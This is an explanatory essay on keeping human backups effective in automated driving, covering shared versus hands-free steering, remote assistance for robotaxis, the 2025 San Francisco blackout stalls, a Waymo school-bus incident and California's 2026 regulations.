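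A plausible reason is that automatic steering breaks the link between drivers' gaze and their hands, as *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains. When people steer, they look where they want to go, and their gaze guides their hands. The paper describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to avoid an obstacle. After automatic steering, they strayed further sideways and came closer to a collision than when they had driven manually throughout. Drivers' gaze is also more scattered in hands-off Level 2 cars, according to research summarised in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*.

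Keeping hands on the wheel did not help in Victor and colleagues' experiment, but those drivers only had to hold the wheel while the car steered, so the experiment did not test shared steering. Shared steering gives the driver something to do, and if she stops, she can soon see it from the car's position in the lane. It would also give a drowsiness detector some steering to analyse.

Even so, a driver who steers may expect the car to brake. Shared steering might have made the San Antonio driver look up more often, but he still might not have braked in time. It also cannot make people more attentive than they are in manual driving, when some also text or drive drunk.

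Shared steering probably has to be compulsory to keep a driver ready. BlueCruise allowed drivers to make small steering corrections, but its hands-free mode did not require any. The San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seems to have been resting her forearms on it.

The driver could instead steer, with the car taking over only when a camera detects that she has looked away. This would keep her in practice. But if she learned that the car always took over, she might look away on purpose. Hiding the backup from her might prevent this, but it would be hard to keep secret from an owner for long.

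Carmakers are moving towards hands-free driving. Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that Ford announced a second-generation BlueCruise in December 2026. It will steer from a motorway's entrance ramp to its exit under the driver's supervision, and will arrive in a pickup truck in 2027. Many other carmakers are developing systems that cover a whole journey.

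As these systems improve, drivers will need to intervene less often and will have more reason to trust the car. In an IIHS survey cited by the NTSB, 12 to 52 per cent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving.

There is better evidence for shared steering than for hands-free driving as a way to keep drivers engaged, but these studies measured behaviour rather than crashes. Until there is better evidence, it would be sensible to limit hands-free driving to speeds at which the car can reliably stop for a stationary vehicle, by day and night, and to require shared steering at higher speeds. Customers may dislike this, because they most want to take their hands off the wheel on long, fast motorway journeys.

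## Can remote staff be the backup for driverless cars?

A robotaxi has no driver on board who must stay attentive. When its software cannot confidently choose an action, it can send a request for guidance to a remote worker, who may be in another country. The worker does not have to watch a reliable machine for hours, because the car alerts her. But she has not seen what led up to the request, and she and her colleagues serve a whole fleet.

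This backup works only if the car recognises that it needs help. In a silent failure, the car asks nothing.

### What remote staff can see and do

In remote assistance, a helper gives the car information or advice, and the car's software does the driving. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance. A remote driver needs a fast, unbroken connection, while a helper can usually take a few seconds to answer a car that has already stopped.

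In early 2026, seven companies described their remote staff in letters to the US senator Edward Markey. The trucking company Aurora (2026) wrote that its staff can only advise, and that if a truck gets no answer, it should do something safe by itself, such as pull off the freeway. At Zoox, a robotaxi company, remote staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and see the car's planned actions. At its rival Motional, the car typically stops and sends remote staff a proposed plan, which they approve or replace with another path. The software checks that the path is safe before the car moves.

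In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the investigation, Senator Edward J. Markey's office also gives figures for how long information takes to travel one way between car and helper.

| Company | Can staff move the car directly? | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Only to get a stopped car off a fast road, at 2 mph | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | No figure given |
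| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 |
| Nuro | No | 200 |
| Motional | No | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Zoox | No | 333 at worst |
| Aurora | No | No figure given |

Waymo had used its 2 mph tool only in training when it replied in February 2026.

At 30 mph, a car travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. A fraction of a second hardly matters when the car is stationary. The helper takes longer than that to think, and according to Waymo's letter, the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds".

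The wait also depends on how many cars share each helper. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. This ratio is a poor measure of their workload, because some cars are parked and most questions are resolved before anyone answers. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

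A fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But the cars sometimes sent a remote helper a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

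In a timeline for California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that traffic signals began to fail around noon, but its cars had little trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests to remote staff rose well above normal and responses slowed. Cars that had requested confirmation would not move until they got a response, so some stood at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a manager later told the city that Waymo had not cancelled trips immediately because its policy was to get passengers to their destinations.

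The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to collect the remaining cars. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic jams.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on emergency services. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire, and a third was in the way at the burning substation. Stopped cars also held up public transport seven times, once for 41 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports of blocked streets peaked between 6 and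 8 p.m., when Waymo had already suspended its service but cars on the road still had to get out of the way.

The city's records probably miss many incidents, because its staff had more urgent work than documenting them. It is also hard to separate the harm the cars did from the gridlock the power cut would have caused anyway.

### How a short question becomes a long wait

An invented example shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose a company has 20 remote staff who each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 300 cars each send one question an hour, the staff receive only 5 a minute, and nobody waits.

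Then the traffic lights fail, and each car asks after every 3 minutes of driving. The queue grows at first, but it does not grow forever, because a car that is waiting asks nothing new. With 40 answers a minute for 300 cars, each car gets one every 7.5 minutes. It spends 3 of those minutes driving and half a minute with a helper, so it waits for the rest:

300/40 − 3 − 0.5 = 4 minutes

At any moment, about 160 of the 300 cars are stopped in the queue, even though every helper is working as fast as before. Small changes to the company's arrangements make a large difference.

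| Change | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 4 minutes |
| Each car asks after 6 minutes of driving | 1 minute |
| Twice as many staff | 15 seconds |
| Half as many cars | 15 seconds |
| Twice as many cars, with the same staff | 11.5 minutes |

Delays can be worse on real streets because robotaxis can block one another, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. A boxed-in car can't move even after staff answer its request, so they may have to deal with the car in front first. Smith suspected that Waymo might also have managed its queue of requests badly, which can make delays spiral.

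The blackout was a common-cause failure because one power cut made hundreds of cars send requests for help at the same time. The Wuhan outage may also have been a common-cause failure.

Smith also questions whether a car that waits in a live lane, where a human driver would not, has reached a minimal risk condition. If it has not, he argues, the car may be closer to Level 3 than Level 4. A Level 4 car is supposed to be its own backup, but the cars at the dark junctions needed a person to get them moving.

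### A wrong answer about a school bus

A quick answer can also be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop on a road like this one. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

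The car prompted a remote helper in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it illegally, four of them before the helper replied. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has given only a preliminary account and has not said why the helper was wrong. Lack of context is a plausible reason, since she had not watched the bus pull up and had to answer a narrow question from whatever the car sent her. Distance and foreign licences, which worry the senator, are unlikely explanations. Waymo's US centres have a typical delay of 150 milliseconds, and the senator's report raises the licence problem only for staff in the Philippines, about half of the total.

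All the companies say their cars can reject unsafe advice. This protection works well if a helper suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist in it. It works less well if the helper has to identify something the car's software can't classify with confidence, because the car then has little basis for rejecting the answer.

The car could instead require two helpers to agree before it passes a possible school bus. Passing a bus that is loading children could kill a child, while waiting a minute for one that is not does very little harm. The helpers' errors would not be fully independent, since both would see the same images, and the second opinion would take up staff time. In the invented example, requiring two helpers for every question would raise the wait from 4 minutes to 11.5, so the requirement makes sense only for the few questions where a wrong answer could be deadly.

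A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software after its cars passed other stopped school buses. The NTSB has since begun to look into another case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

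### Fewer questions, more staff or fewer cars

Waymo's main change after the blackout was to reduce the number of questions its cars ask. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more context, so they ask less often. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals also alerts its staff.

This is probably the most effective way to prevent a backlog in another power cut, because it removes the cause. Little safety is lost if helpers nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, but if they sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of a lorry, the company has removed a safeguard. Waymo has not published how often an answer changed a car's plan. The 7,000 crossings do not show whether the change is safe, because helpers had confirmed some of them.

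Extra staff would help with any surge, but a company cannot train them during an emergency; Motional's training takes about 60 days. Waymo told a city hearing in March that it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Long shifts could reduce the benefit of extra staff. Aurora's helpers work 12 hours at a time, with breaks, and Bridges and colleagues multiply an operator's error rate by five under certain conditions, including a workday that long.

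Taking cars off the road can work as well as adding staff, as the invented example shows. Zoox says it monitors how busy its helpers are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. A company has to remove cars early, while they can still reach somewhere to park.

A time limit on waiting would also help. If nobody answers within, say, 30 seconds, the car could pull over when it has a clear view of the kerb, or cross when its own sensors show that the junction is clear. The remote helper would then be an extra check, and the car would no longer depend on her to clear the road.

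Drills could show whether any of this works. San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans, test them with city agencies and update them as their fleets grow. The city had an early warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on Waymo's hotline over five calls during another emergency and got no effective response.

### What regulators did in 2026

In January, California's utilities regulator asked Waymo how many cars had stopped. The company at first claimed the figures were confidential, then released the totals at the end of the month. The city still lacks details of where the cars stopped and for how long, which it says it needs for emergency planning.

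On 28 April, California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles, which the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls a comprehensive update. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports. They must also report immobilised vehicles, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

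The 30-second rule addresses the hold times, but answering quickly does not guarantee that the car will be moved quickly. When the ambulance was delayed, city staff first called Waymo at 5:28 p.m. and were still asking at 5:55 when a crew would arrive. The two-minute rule is closer to what an ambulance needs, though an order to leave does not help if the car is stuck.

The rules also set training standards for remote staff. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that remote drivers need a permit, while remote assistants need only a driving licence. A licence shows that an assistant once learned the rules of the road, though not necessarily those where the cars operate. Regular tests on recorded scenes, with a published error rate for each type of question, would be better evidence that an assistant can do this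 job. There is no federal standard for remote assistance, but Senator Edward J. Markey's office says he is working on legislation.

In November 2026, Waymos blocked San Francisco streets again, this time during floods, and the company paused its service there. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that seemed unable or unwilling to drive through water, so slow answers from remote staff may not have been the cause. The same week, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo also recalled its cars because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where police direct traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). An update for dark traffic signals does not prepare a car for any of these situations.

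### How much does the safety record prove?

Waymo's best argument is its safety record over its first 127 million driverless miles, when its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. In San Francisco, they had 88 per cent fewer. These results reflect any mistakes by remote staff, so on ordinary days a car with remote help seems much safer than a human driver.

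However, a crash rate does not include an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late, and a few bad evenings barely affect an average over 127 million miles. The risk from a shared failure also grows with the fleet. If 800 cars can block a few dozen junctions, several thousand could block evacuation routes after an earthquake, even if each car is as safe as before. Waymo's record is a good reason to keep the cars on the road, but a company that wants to add thousands more should first show that its cars can clear the streets without waiting for a person to answer.
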